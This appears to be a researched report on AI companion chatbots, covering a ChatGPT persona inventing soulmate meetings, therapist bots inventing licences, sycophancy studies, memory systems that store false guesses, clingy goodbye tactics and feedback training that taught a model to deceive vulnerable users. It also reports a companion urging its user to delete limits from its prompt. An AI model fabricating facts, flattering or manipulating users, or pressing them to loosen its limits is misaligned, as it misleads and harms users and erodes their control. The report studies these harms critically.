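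Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, quotes from transcripts that Small shared with NPR. The chatbot told Small that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives, and that in one of them, in 1949, they had owned a feminist bookstore together. It said they would meet again just before sunset on 27 April, by a bench overlooking the sea at a nature reserve near Santa Barbara.

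Small visited the reserve beforehand and couldn't find the bench, so the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She asked whether the soulmate, whom it called Aven, was real, and it replied, "She is not theoretical. She is not imaginary." On the planned evening, Small waited in the cold until after dark. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice and apologised for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life. It then went back to the Solara voice and said the soulmate hadn't been ready. It later named a bookstore in Los Angeles and a time, 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. Small went there too, and when nobody came she stopped believing the chatbot.

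A prediction with a date and a place is easy to test, and Small tested this one repeatedly. The story continued after the missing bench and the empty beach because the chatbot could always change it. In its apology, the chatbot gave the true answer before going back to the fiction, so ignorance can't have been the whole problem.

Small seems to have configured very little of this. Neither report mentions any persona text, and she told Bond that she had never asked for role-play or brought up past lives first. Both outlets saw her transcripts but rely on her memory for the opening exchange, so an earlier message may have steered the chatbot this way. It also had other material to draw on. Small had been writing fiction with it for well over a year, and that April OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations. Small blames this change for her experience and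 for similar ones among people she has met since. The timing fits, but the same month OpenAI also withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. She says the chatbot reflected what she wanted to hear and was "also expanding upon" it.

### The therapists on Instagram

The false claims made by Instagram's user-written characters seem to have come from the model. Meta's AI Studio lets people create characters and publish them for others. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described a reporter's tests of several therapist characters. One said it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, a board certification and over ten years' experience. It gave its licence number as LP94372 and offered to help the reporter look it up. Most of the therapy characters produced similar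 credentials when pressed, including some the reporter had made.

The process is the same as with Daniel and Kate. "Therapist" implies a licence, just as "boyfriend of two years" implies memories, and a direct question about credentials calls for a specific answer. The model was presumably trained on many professional profiles, so it can produce an answer in the expected form.

404 Media describes the credentials as part of the character's "back story". A psychologist's made-up licence number would be harmless in a detective story, but the reporter had opened one of these conversations by saying, "I'm severely depressed". Someone who says that and means it may decide how much to disclose, or whether to look for a human therapist, based on the answer. Unlike a claim about Kate's motives, a licence number is easy to check against a public register, but the offer to help with the check probably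 makes people feel that they don't need to.

### When the user supplies the story

A companion can also give the user a distorted picture of someone without inventing anything. If a user tells her companion, Daniel, that Kate never washes up, borrows her clothes and pays the rent late, he may conclude that Kate is selfish. He has only the user's account, which may leave out that Kate does all the cooking.

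Models often accept the user's description of a situation. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The models accepted the assumptions in the question 90% of the time, and the humans 60%. For example, someone who asks how to approach a difficult coworker tends to get tips for handling difficult coworkers, with no suggestion that the coworker may be reasonable.

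This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the main study of its effects on relationships. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

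They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded someone, over eight rounds of live chat. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed the average answers, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

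| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined disputes. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages written after a critical reply and 50% of those written after an endorsing one. This may be partly because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. After the live chat, people rated the endorsing chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

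The effects are smaller for real conflicts than for imaginary ones, as one would expect, because people already have an opinion about a quarrel they were in. The size of the effects is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral condition. Participants who talked to the critical chatbot had just heard for eight rounds that their behaviour was unacceptable, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured only what people intended to do, after a single conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to. Nobody has shown whether the effect grows over months of talking to a companion the user loves.

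Newer models still often side with whoever describes the conflict. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) had models judge 1,000 conflicts twice, once as told by each side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both storytellers of blame in 82.3% of the conflicts through the developer interface, but in only 43% through the public app. ChatGPT-5.3 did so more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. Researchers mostly test models through the developer interface, so their results may not reflect what the public sees.

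A persona can also make a model take sides. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that a model with a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides of blame in 63% of 1,591 conflicts. Many people would want a loving companion to take their side, so a persona that prevents insults to the user could also make the companion less fair to other people.

### Why the two problems need different remedies

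A maker could try to stop invented claims by removing every statement about Kate that has no source in the user's messages. This would remove the story that Kate laughs at the user behind her back, but not the judgment that Kate is selfish, which the user's messages support.

Having Daniel consider Kate's point of view can make him less one-sided, but it can also lead to more invention. He might say that Kate is under pressure at work and too proud to mention it, which is kinder to her but still made up. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, cites 25 experiments on how well people understand each other. People became more accurate when they asked for the other person's view, but not when they tried to imagine it. A model that has never interacted with Kate is unlikely to do better than people who know each other.

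To avoid inventing claims, the companion needs to say only what it has a source for and be able to say that it doesn't know. If it makes a judgement after hearing only one account, it needs to make that clear and encourage the user to talk to Kate.

Labels may also work better against Daniel's gossip than against his verdict on Kate. A reminder that he is fictional gives the user a good reason to ignore the gossip, but less reason to doubt the verdict, since she knows that the facts behind it came from her. In the second of the imagined disputes, participants trusted a reply less if they believed that an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. The warm and neutral styles had similar effects, so making Daniel less affectionate probably wouldn't help either.

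### How often it happens

Nobody seems to have measured how often companions invent claims about users' relationships. Zhang and colleagues' study of Replika had no category for such claims, and studies of character hallucination test whether a reply suits the role.

Chen's figure of about 40% is the closest available, but it concerns the model's own past and comes from messages that Chen chose because they invite such stories. The rate in ordinary conversation could be far lower. Claims about other people could also be rarer than claims about the model itself, or more common if the persona is jealous.

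*RealCompanion* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it draws on ten real relationships between people and an AI companion. Researchers had three AI systems reconstruct each person's profile from the chats. For every 100 details the systems recovered correctly, they added 70 to 80 that weren't in the reference profile. Some of these extra details may be true but missing from the reference. The systems were also writing profiles, which users might never see, rather than replies. Still, the result suggests that systems often go beyond the evidence when they describe a user.

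Screenshots can't fill this gap, because a researcher who reads that Kate has been gossiping can't tell whether the user mentioned it a month earlier or was playing a game with Daniel. A better test would use simulated users with a fixed set of facts about their friends and partners. Researchers would have models play both gentle and jealous companions, then check each statement about a supposedly real person against everything the model had received. They would need to report results separately for different kinds of message, since in Chen's experiments changing what the user said was enough to raise the rate from almost nothing to 40%.

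## How stored memories preserve a companion's guesses

The user may soon forget gossip that Daniel, her boyfriend persona, made up about her flatmate Kate. But if the software saves the gossip as a memory record, it can reappear months later, looking just like the things she really told him.

### From a guess to a "fact"

Long-term memory is a job for the software around the language model. After a reply or at the end of a conversation, the software has a model pick out what seems worth keeping and saves the result as short notes. When the user writes again, it adds some of these notes to the prompt, often the ones most similar to her new message. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, describe a cycle of this kind, which in simplified form is

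*M*ₙ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₙ, *q*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Here *M*ₙ is the set of notes before exchange *n*, *q*ₙ is the user's message, *a*ₙ is the companion's reply and *U* is the updating step. Because the reply is one of the inputs, anything Daniel makes up can end up in the notes and influence what he says next.

One invented error might go through the cycle like this:

1. The user asks Daniel whether Kate has said anything about her, and he replies that Kate has probably been telling people she's a nightmare to live with.
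2. The user changes the subject. That night a model extracts notes from the conversation, including "Kate tells people the user is a nightmare to live with". The word "probably" has gone, and so has any sign that the remark came from Daniel.
3. Three weeks later, the user mentions that she's going to a party with Kate, and the software adds the note to the prompt.
4. Daniel accuses her of preferring a woman who mocks her to a man who loves her.
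5. She tells him that Kate never said any such thing. Depending on the software, her denial might replace the note, sit next to it, or produce a new note that she always defends Kate.

At step 4 the model's prompt contains a note that supports the accusation, so the model is no longer guessing. A safety check that only compared Daniel's replies with his stored memories would find nothing wrong.

The second step often goes wrong in tests. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on long, model-generated conversations in which an AI sometimes mentioned a false detail that the user never confirmed. In one example, the AI called a supportive friend Mark, the user named Joseph instead, and the memory system saved Mark. On the shorter of two sets of conversations, four of the five memory systems stored between 43% and 55% of the false details. The fifth, Memobase, stored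 19%, but it also missed 85% of what it should have saved.

An assistant can even record a user's silence as consent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis. In some conversations the assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches, and the user moved on without responding. Of the unanswered proposals that stayed in memory, the assistants recorded 86 to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. Daniel's gossip is a claim rather than a proposal, but the software could similarly record it as confirmed because the user is silent at step 2.

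Other false notes overstate something the user did say. *MemGuard* (2026) calls this a "spurious inference" and gives the example of a note that the user has an anxiety disorder, based on a much weaker remark. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that two memory systems had written about test conversations. Even after a search of the earlier conversation for evidence, 17 to 21% of the notes remained unsupported. This can happen when a system joins two true facts with a "because". If Daniel's user argued with Kate over the rent and later looked at flats online, the system might record that she is moving out because of Kate. When Liu and Zhao had models decide which notes to keep, the models kept 59 to 89% of the unsupported ones, so a second model isn't a reliable filter.

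None of these tests used a companion with a persona. The *HaluMem* conversations included false details on purpose, so the percentages measure how often a system stores a guess once the AI has made one, not how many false notes an ordinary user accumulates.

### Whose statements count as evidence

Feng and colleagues examined what open-source companion software allows into memory. From 93 eligible projects, they selected twelve: four companions, four assistants, three add-on components and Letta Code, which its makers present as both a companion and an assistant. The assistants served as a comparison because they use much the same mechanisms for a different purpose. For each project, the researchers traced what it stores, how it defines the persona, when it contacts the user, what it does in the background and what it can do outside the chat. They read code, prompts and documentation but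 didn't run any of the systems, so their findings show what the designs allow but not how often anything goes wrong.

GAIA, an assistant, treats the user's own statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's claims. Daniel's remark about Kate would stay out of its memory if the model followed this rule, which is only an instruction in a prompt. Miru, a companion app, by contrast, stores the model's impressions of the user, including her emotional triggers and habits, and an account of how the relationship is developing. "She suspects that Kate is laughing at her" would be a normal entry, and it could be stored without asking the user whether it was true.

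N.E.K.O, another companion, is somewhere in between. One of its processing modes skips stretches of conversation in which the user wrote nothing. That wouldn't keep out the gossip, because the user took part in that conversation. However, N.E.K.O also prompts the model to preserve the user's corrections in summaries, so her denial should at least appear next to the claim.

Companions and assistants overlap. Sentient, an assistant, records facts about health and relationships, and Letta Code's standard template prompts for the user's motivations and frustrations. Storing impressions is also useful, because someone who is anxious about her flatmate may never say so outright, and a companion that kept only literal statements would miss it. The risk comes from storing impressions in the same form as statements, so that the model can't distinguish them later.

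### What a correction leaves behind

Feng and colleagues found that most of the systems they examined don't immediately remove a corrected memory, though users probably expect them to. GAIA and the companion pulse keep replaced facts alongside the current ones. The assistant Leon marks a deleted record and erases it only after a retention period. Keeping old versions can be sensible because it lets the software undo a mistaken change, but a record that is no longer used can still be in storage.

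The memory component Ombre Brain imitates human forgetting. It scores each memory for importance and emotion, and memories fade into an archive unless they are important, intense or often recalled. A false memory about Kate could persist under this scheme because it would cause intense arguments and the companion would recall it in each one, while the memory of the afternoon when Kate lent the user a coat faded.

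In some designs, one correction also can't undo the effect of repetition. Lita, the companion built by Ikeda and Ishikawa, was meant to give each new observation about a user a confidence of 0.3, add 0.1 whenever a similar observation turned up, and subtract 0.15 for a contradiction. If Daniel used these rules and his suspicion about Kate came up three more times, its confidence would rise to 0.6. One denial would lower it only to 0.45, and the user would need a second to return it to 0.3. In practice, the software fault kept Lita's confidence values from ever rising.

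To test what it takes to get rid of an error, Xiao and colleagues inserted a false statement into the third turn of simulated conversations and followed the cases in which the system saved it. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the share of replies containing the error in the next turn was 58 percentage points higher than in otherwise identical conversations without the false statement. Twelve turns later, the difference was 4 points. But an error that no longer appeared in ordinary replies could still be in memory and come up again when someone asked about it directly.

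The researchers then repaired some of the conversations shortly after the error. Restoring only the dialogue reduced the error's remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. If this holds for larger models and for gossip, a user who deletes Daniel's accusation from the chat but leaves the note will probably hear it again. The researchers could restore a clean copy of everything, which users usually can't do.

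Telling the companion that something has changed also doesn't reliably update its memory. When the simulated users in *HaluMem* gave new information about themselves, six memory systems updated their records correctly between 5% and 62% of the time on the shorter set. These figures somewhat overstate the problem for Daniel's user, because the systems often failed to update facts they had never stored, and his gossip is already in the notes.

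### When the user goes quiet

Stored memories matter even more when the companion writes first, because the model has no new message from the user to guide it, only its instructions and whatever the software has saved.

In the projects that Feng and colleagues studied, assistants generally need a useful reason to contact the user, such as a reminder, but companions may do so because of the relationship alone. Miru's prompt tells the model that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness. While the app is running, Miru also adjusts numbers that represent its own mood and the user's as the absence grows. The companion pulse uses the same information more innocently, telling the model how long the user has been away so that the model doesn't answer a message from days ago as if she had just sent it.

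Some systems also write new memories during the gap. When pulse wakes the model, the model can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the software saves a short note and includes it in later prompts. Daniel could therefore "remember" an afternoon spent waiting. The assistant OpenClaw has an optional job called "dreaming", which moves notes from recent use into permanent memory without notifying the user. In a companion with a similar job, a guess about Kate could become a permanent memory without the user knowing.

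A companion can send a reproachful message without being instructed to. Suppose Daniel's user goes away for the weekend with Kate and doesn't open the app, and that his software works like Miru's. By Sunday evening, his prompt contains a description of a protective boyfriend who can't stand Kate, a note that Kate mocks the user, and a record of two days of silence that may mean coldness. "Hope Kate's worth it" is a likely next message, though everyone who wrote part of that prompt may have meant well. Miru's own prompt includes an instruction to keep contact light and not demand a reply, so a gentler character might just say hello.

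This is an inference from the design, because nobody ran the software to see what it would send. It resembles what happened to the young woman whose Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with another man. But Character.AI doesn't publish its code, so those notifications could have had a different cause.

### What happens to a "no"

Whether a companion stops when the user asks it to depends largely on whether the limit is in code or in a prompt. A check in code blocks a message whatever the model has written, but the model may not follow an instruction in a prompt. Miru's code checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers a message, and N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the companion says goodbye. In dylan-heartbeat, the model's output determines whether the companion stays silent.

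Feng and colleagues found just as much variety in what happens after a user turns something down.

| System | Result of a refusal | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to a mini-game comes later | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become rarer | Code, after a model has judged that the user meant no |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model is supposed not to repeat the offer | An instruction in the prompt |
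| Miru (companion) | The response goes into the record of the relationship | No fixed rule, but the record can affect later messages |

Leon's method depends on interpretation, so it could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or miss a polite one. Miru's method is the most worrying for a jealous persona. If Daniel suggests a chat and the user answers that she's out with Kate, a N.E.K.O-style rule would make him wait longer before asking again. A Miru-style record might state that she turned him down for Kate. The wait would end, but the record could affect his messages for months, and the researchers found no code that would show it to her.

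### Why builders felt that the companion had chosen

Interviews by Feng and colleagues suggest that people who build such systems can see a reproachful message as more than the output of a timer and some notes. The ten women they interviewed were between 19 and 37 years old, and nine described their companion as a romantic partner. They could explain the mechanisms they had set up, but still felt that their companions made choices of their own.

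One user had mentioned in passing that she regretted not going to a particular school. Later, after a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked, and she was deeply moved. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". She was partly right, because the model had produced the idea of looking up the school, although she had set the timer and provided the search tool. Feng and colleagues conclude that people see autonomy exactly where the configuration leaves a decision to the model.

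Her companion had presumably stored the remark about the school, since the idea would otherwise have been an odd coincidence. The same mechanism could bring up a false memory about Kate, and a user who attributes the kind gesture to her companion will find it hard not to attribute the accusation to him too. Knowing the cause doesn't necessarily take away the hurt. Another participant felt hurt when her companion failed to remember her, although she knew it was an engineering problem.

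Treating the companion as a partner also affected how closely some of the women supervised it. One rarely interfered with its diaries. The woman with the school story worked hard on an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals and perhaps keep some letters private from her. A third deleted much of her system prompt at her companion's "strong suggestion", because it had called the text too controlling. These decisions make sense within a relationship, but they could also leave a false record unread or remove a limit from a prompt because the companion objected to it. Firm limits tended to come after something had gone wrong. One woman gave her companion read-only access to files after it had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

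The researchers recruited all ten women from one social media platform, looking for people who had built or modified a companion and had a lasting relationship with it. People who add a timer to make their companion seem more alive are probably more inclined than most to see what it then does as a sign that it has a will of its own. The researchers also didn't check how the women's systems worked.

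### False and outdated memories in commercial products

Companies rarely publish their memory code, so outsiders have to test it through the chat window. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika this way in June and July 2026. The researchers created two fictional people with 83 kinds of personal detail, revealed the details in conversation, and later tried to retrieve them with various questions. They used unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely.

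After the researchers deleted all memories and chat histories, every product still revealed some of the details, in an average of 17.8% of responses for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. Replika was particularly likely to reveal details about mental health. On average, specific questions also recovered about 21 percentage points more than the products' memory pages displayed. A user who looks for the note about Kate may therefore not find it, and deleting everything may not remove it. But the audit tested whether products retained true details about fictional people, not how often they store false ones.

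Outdated memories also cause errors. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) analysed 25 recommendation errors by the best-performing system and found that 16 happened because the system hadn't dropped an old preference. Daniel would make a similar error if he held a grudge over the rent long after the user and Kate had settled it.

For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about memory in companion and other chatbots, and heard about similar problems. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another participant wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. "He does not respect my current choice," the participant said. In both cases, the companion recalled accurate information but did not account for the changed situation.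 A third participant, who used general chatbots for venting and advice, reported bad experiences with memory every three or four days.

False memories may be more common than app reviews suggest, since the reviews make forgetting look like the main problem. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, quotes users who are tired of repeating themselves, including one who wrote, "It forgets my whole persona's details". A user notices at once if Daniel forgets her name, but she wasn't there when Kate supposedly insulted her, so she can't tell from the chat that his memory of it is false.

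## Whether commercial incentives encourage conflict and jealousy

When Daniel, the boyfriend persona, argues over a false memory about Kate, the user will want to keep typing to defend herself against an unfair accusation, and perhaps to make up afterwards. Many companion apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases when people chat more. One hypothesis is therefore that jealousy, neediness and quarrels keep people talking, so companies that select for engagement end up with companions that behave this way.

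Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, make the general case. They argue that a companion app can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, because its most dependent users are also its most valuable ones. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, and it leaves open how they would lead to a jealous reply. There are three main possibilities:

- Deliberate design: a company writes instructions or training examples that make companions act jealous or resist goodbyes.
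- Training on user data: a company trains its model to earn more thumbs-ups or longer chats, and the model learns to cling or quarrel because this works, although nobody asked for it.
- Pricing: the quarrel has some other cause, but a message limit or paywall turns it into income.

It isn't obvious that quarrels are good business. Roughly,

profit from a quarrel = *m* × *v* − *c* × *L*

Here *m* is the number of extra messages, *v* is the profit on each, *c* is the increase in the chance that the user leaves for good, and *L* is the future profit lost if they do. Suppose a quarrel adds 20 messages that each earn a tenth of a cent from advertising, and a user is worth $30 in future profit. The quarrel brings in two cents, so it loses money if it drives away more than one user in 1,500. If one quarrel in 20 leads to a $5 purchase instead, the average quarrel brings in 25 cents and breaks even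 if it drives away one user in 120. With a flat subscription and unlimited messages, *v* is negative, because each extra reply adds computing costs but no revenue.

These figures are hypothetical, but they show why the type of business matters and how a company could encourage quarrels by mistake. A team that tracks only messages sees the gain immediately, while the losses come months later as cancelled subscriptions. If reconciling strengthens the relationship, however, *c* could be negative, and quarrels could both increase messages and reduce cancellations.

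### Clingy goodbyes

The best evidence about commercial companions concerns what they do when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that people said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that, for an app that earns from engagement, a goodbye is "a moment that you are tempted to leverage".

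The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this test 200 times per app, using a new account or conversation each time. The paper calls these farewells "real", although a model wrote the user's side. Two of the researchers sorted the companions' replies and found six manipulative tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, claiming to suffer, pressing them with questions, ignoring the goodbye and refusing to let them go.

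| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Shows adverts | Sells premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the five apps that sell extras was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave, and De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that a company's aims shape its product. But Flourish offers a single supportive companion, whereas the researchers picked popular characters from the screen on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Many of those characters may have had romantic or possessive personas, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the business model from that of the persona. Advertising doesn't explain the ranking either,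 since Chai shows adverts and had the lowest rate of the five.

Many of the replies were also mild. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say. Going by the published percentages, the chatbots on the five apps claimed to suffer in about 8% of all replies and tried to restrain the user in about 5%. The researchers had no category for jealousy.

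In an experiment testing whether the tactics work, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

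| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
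| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 14 times, comes from comparing the messages in the first two rows. It is so large partly because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept people chatting for little more than a minute and a half. In another experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

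Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick burst of replies. This gives some support to the quarrel hypothesis, especially for apps that limit free messages, because an angry burst uses up the allowance quickly. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

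The last column is evidence against the hypothesis. Restraint and neediness made people much more eager to leave the app, while the curiosity hook kept them longest with no detectable downside. A company that chose tactics for profit would therefore do better with curiosity hooks than with possessive companions. In a webinar summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that the curiosity hook has less effect on people who suspect manipulation. He told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing this tactic, which makes it particularly worrying.

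However, these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes or were only imagining an app, and nobody cancelled anything. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, as the researchers expected so soon, but it could matter a great deal after a year. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she was about to delete her Replika, its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in for the study several years later, it told her it had missed her.

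### What models learn from approval

Companies can also train a chatbot to manipulate users without intending to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Simulated users gave the model's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each round of training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through.

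In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) describes one of them, a fictional former addict called Pedro. The model advised him to take methamphetamine, but only when its memory indicated that he depended on its guidance. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. If a companion learned to pick quarrels only with people who respond to them, average scores could hide that too.

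But this model learned to please people. An accusation of infidelity is unlikely to earn a thumbs-up, so training on immediate approval should make quarrels rarer. A quarrel might bring someone back the next day, but a model would learn this only if its training rewarded later results, such as return visits or total messages. Williams and colleagues trained on one or two exchanges at a time. They also tried up to ten exchanges, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

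Later evidence from real users also suggests that the result depends on what a company rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to earn more "love" reactions. Users tend to give these at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say "bye" more often. The share of its messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training. Rather than clinging to users, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

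The best-known case in a real product is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. According to The Washington Post, the company had used versions of the methods that Williams and colleagues tested, including training the model to get thumbs-ups from users. OpenAI said the model had been "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it hadn't treated the problem as serious enough to stop the launch.

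That anger was presumably the user's own, often at other people, so training for approval could make Daniel sweeter to the user and nastier about Kate. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred chatbots that took their side. They warn that developers have little reason to curb this tendency and that positive feedback can reinforce it. So there is fairly good evidence that commercial training encourages flattery and one-sided verdicts, but nobody seems to have shown that it encourages jealousy or insults.

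### Intent and effect

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes seven designs that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship, so that users put the product's interests ahead of their own. It draws on interviews with people in AI romances, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. One is baiting users into arguments, which exploits the wish to answer a false accusation or repair a relationship. Others include soliciting care and isolating users from other people.

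The idea extends older research on deceptive web design, such as countdown timers that rush shoppers into buying. A countdown timer is evidence of a company's decision because someone had to build it. A jealous message does not necessarily show such a decision, since the model can produce one from a persona and a conversation. When a quarrel on BIMOBIMO used up a woman's free messages, the company had set the message limit deliberately, as it would a timer, but it may not have intended the chatbot to quarrel with her.

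Some of the examples are hard to see as sales techniques. Claude wrote an essay for one participant and added an acknowledgement thanking its "human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love, and a relationship followed. The researchers class the acknowledgement as manufactured intimacy, and it may well have had that effect, but it seems an unlikely way to sell subscriptions.

The list also includes excessive validation and gaslighting (making users doubt their own thoughts). Hiniker and colleagues suggest a way to make money from each. But if agreeing with users and contradicting them can both be profitable, the profit motive doesn't predict which a companion will do, so the concept is more useful for describing harm than for explaining it.

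Hiniker and colleagues accept that future patterns of this kind could emerge by accident from training. Chen and Hiniker go further and conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto users tightly". Their interviews and chat excerpts show only what the companions did, so they can't establish that. There were also exceptions, such as when the Replika user said she would like to talk to people instead. Her companion agreed that it might be good for her, although it added that she always had it in the meantime.

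A model's own explanations don't prove intent either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users call ChatGPT's flattery a business decision, while others see it as a side effect of training or blame users themselves.

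Whether the company intended its companions to start quarrels makes little difference to a user who pays to end one, since the user loses the money either way. Intent matters more for judging the company, but a company that planned nothing can still become responsible if it learns that its companions start quarrels, sees that sales rise afterwards and chooses not to change them.

### The case that jealousy comes from fiction

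The rival explanation is that companion chatbots would write jealous replies even without a commercial incentive. Fiction has many possessive lovers, and a few words of persona text can lead a model to imitate one. Some replies in the audit of goodbyes read like romance fiction. For example, "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" is a stage direction, and a model that has learned from role-play could easily write it without any reward for engagement.

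Open-source companions can also contain the ingredients for conflict and jealousy, even though someone who builds one at home has no subscription to sell to herself. In Miru, one of the projects that Feng and colleagues examined, the developers tell the model that a long absence may be a sign of coldness. They may simply have thought that a companion should notice when someone is away.

Finally, hostility drives customers away. When chatbots tried to restrain users or acted needy, people's intention to leave rose by 28 and 24 points out of 100, respectively. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide was afraid to try another AI relationship. On this view, jealousy is a defect that a sensible company would pay to remove.

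This account of where jealousy comes from is convincing, but the evidence has gaps. Nobody seems to have measured how often non-commercial companions act jealous. The figures on leaving come from people with no attachment to the app. Some users also want a bit of friction. Muldoon and Parke cite research in which men on a Replika forum enjoyed some "sassiness" from their AI girlfriends.

Commercial incentives can also amplify users' taste for dramatic fiction. If an app decides which characters to display first by how long people chat with them, that taste will push possessive boyfriends up the list. This could happen without anyone changing the model or intending harm. It would be consistent with the study by Wei and colleagues, in which popular characters tended to give more unsafe answers.

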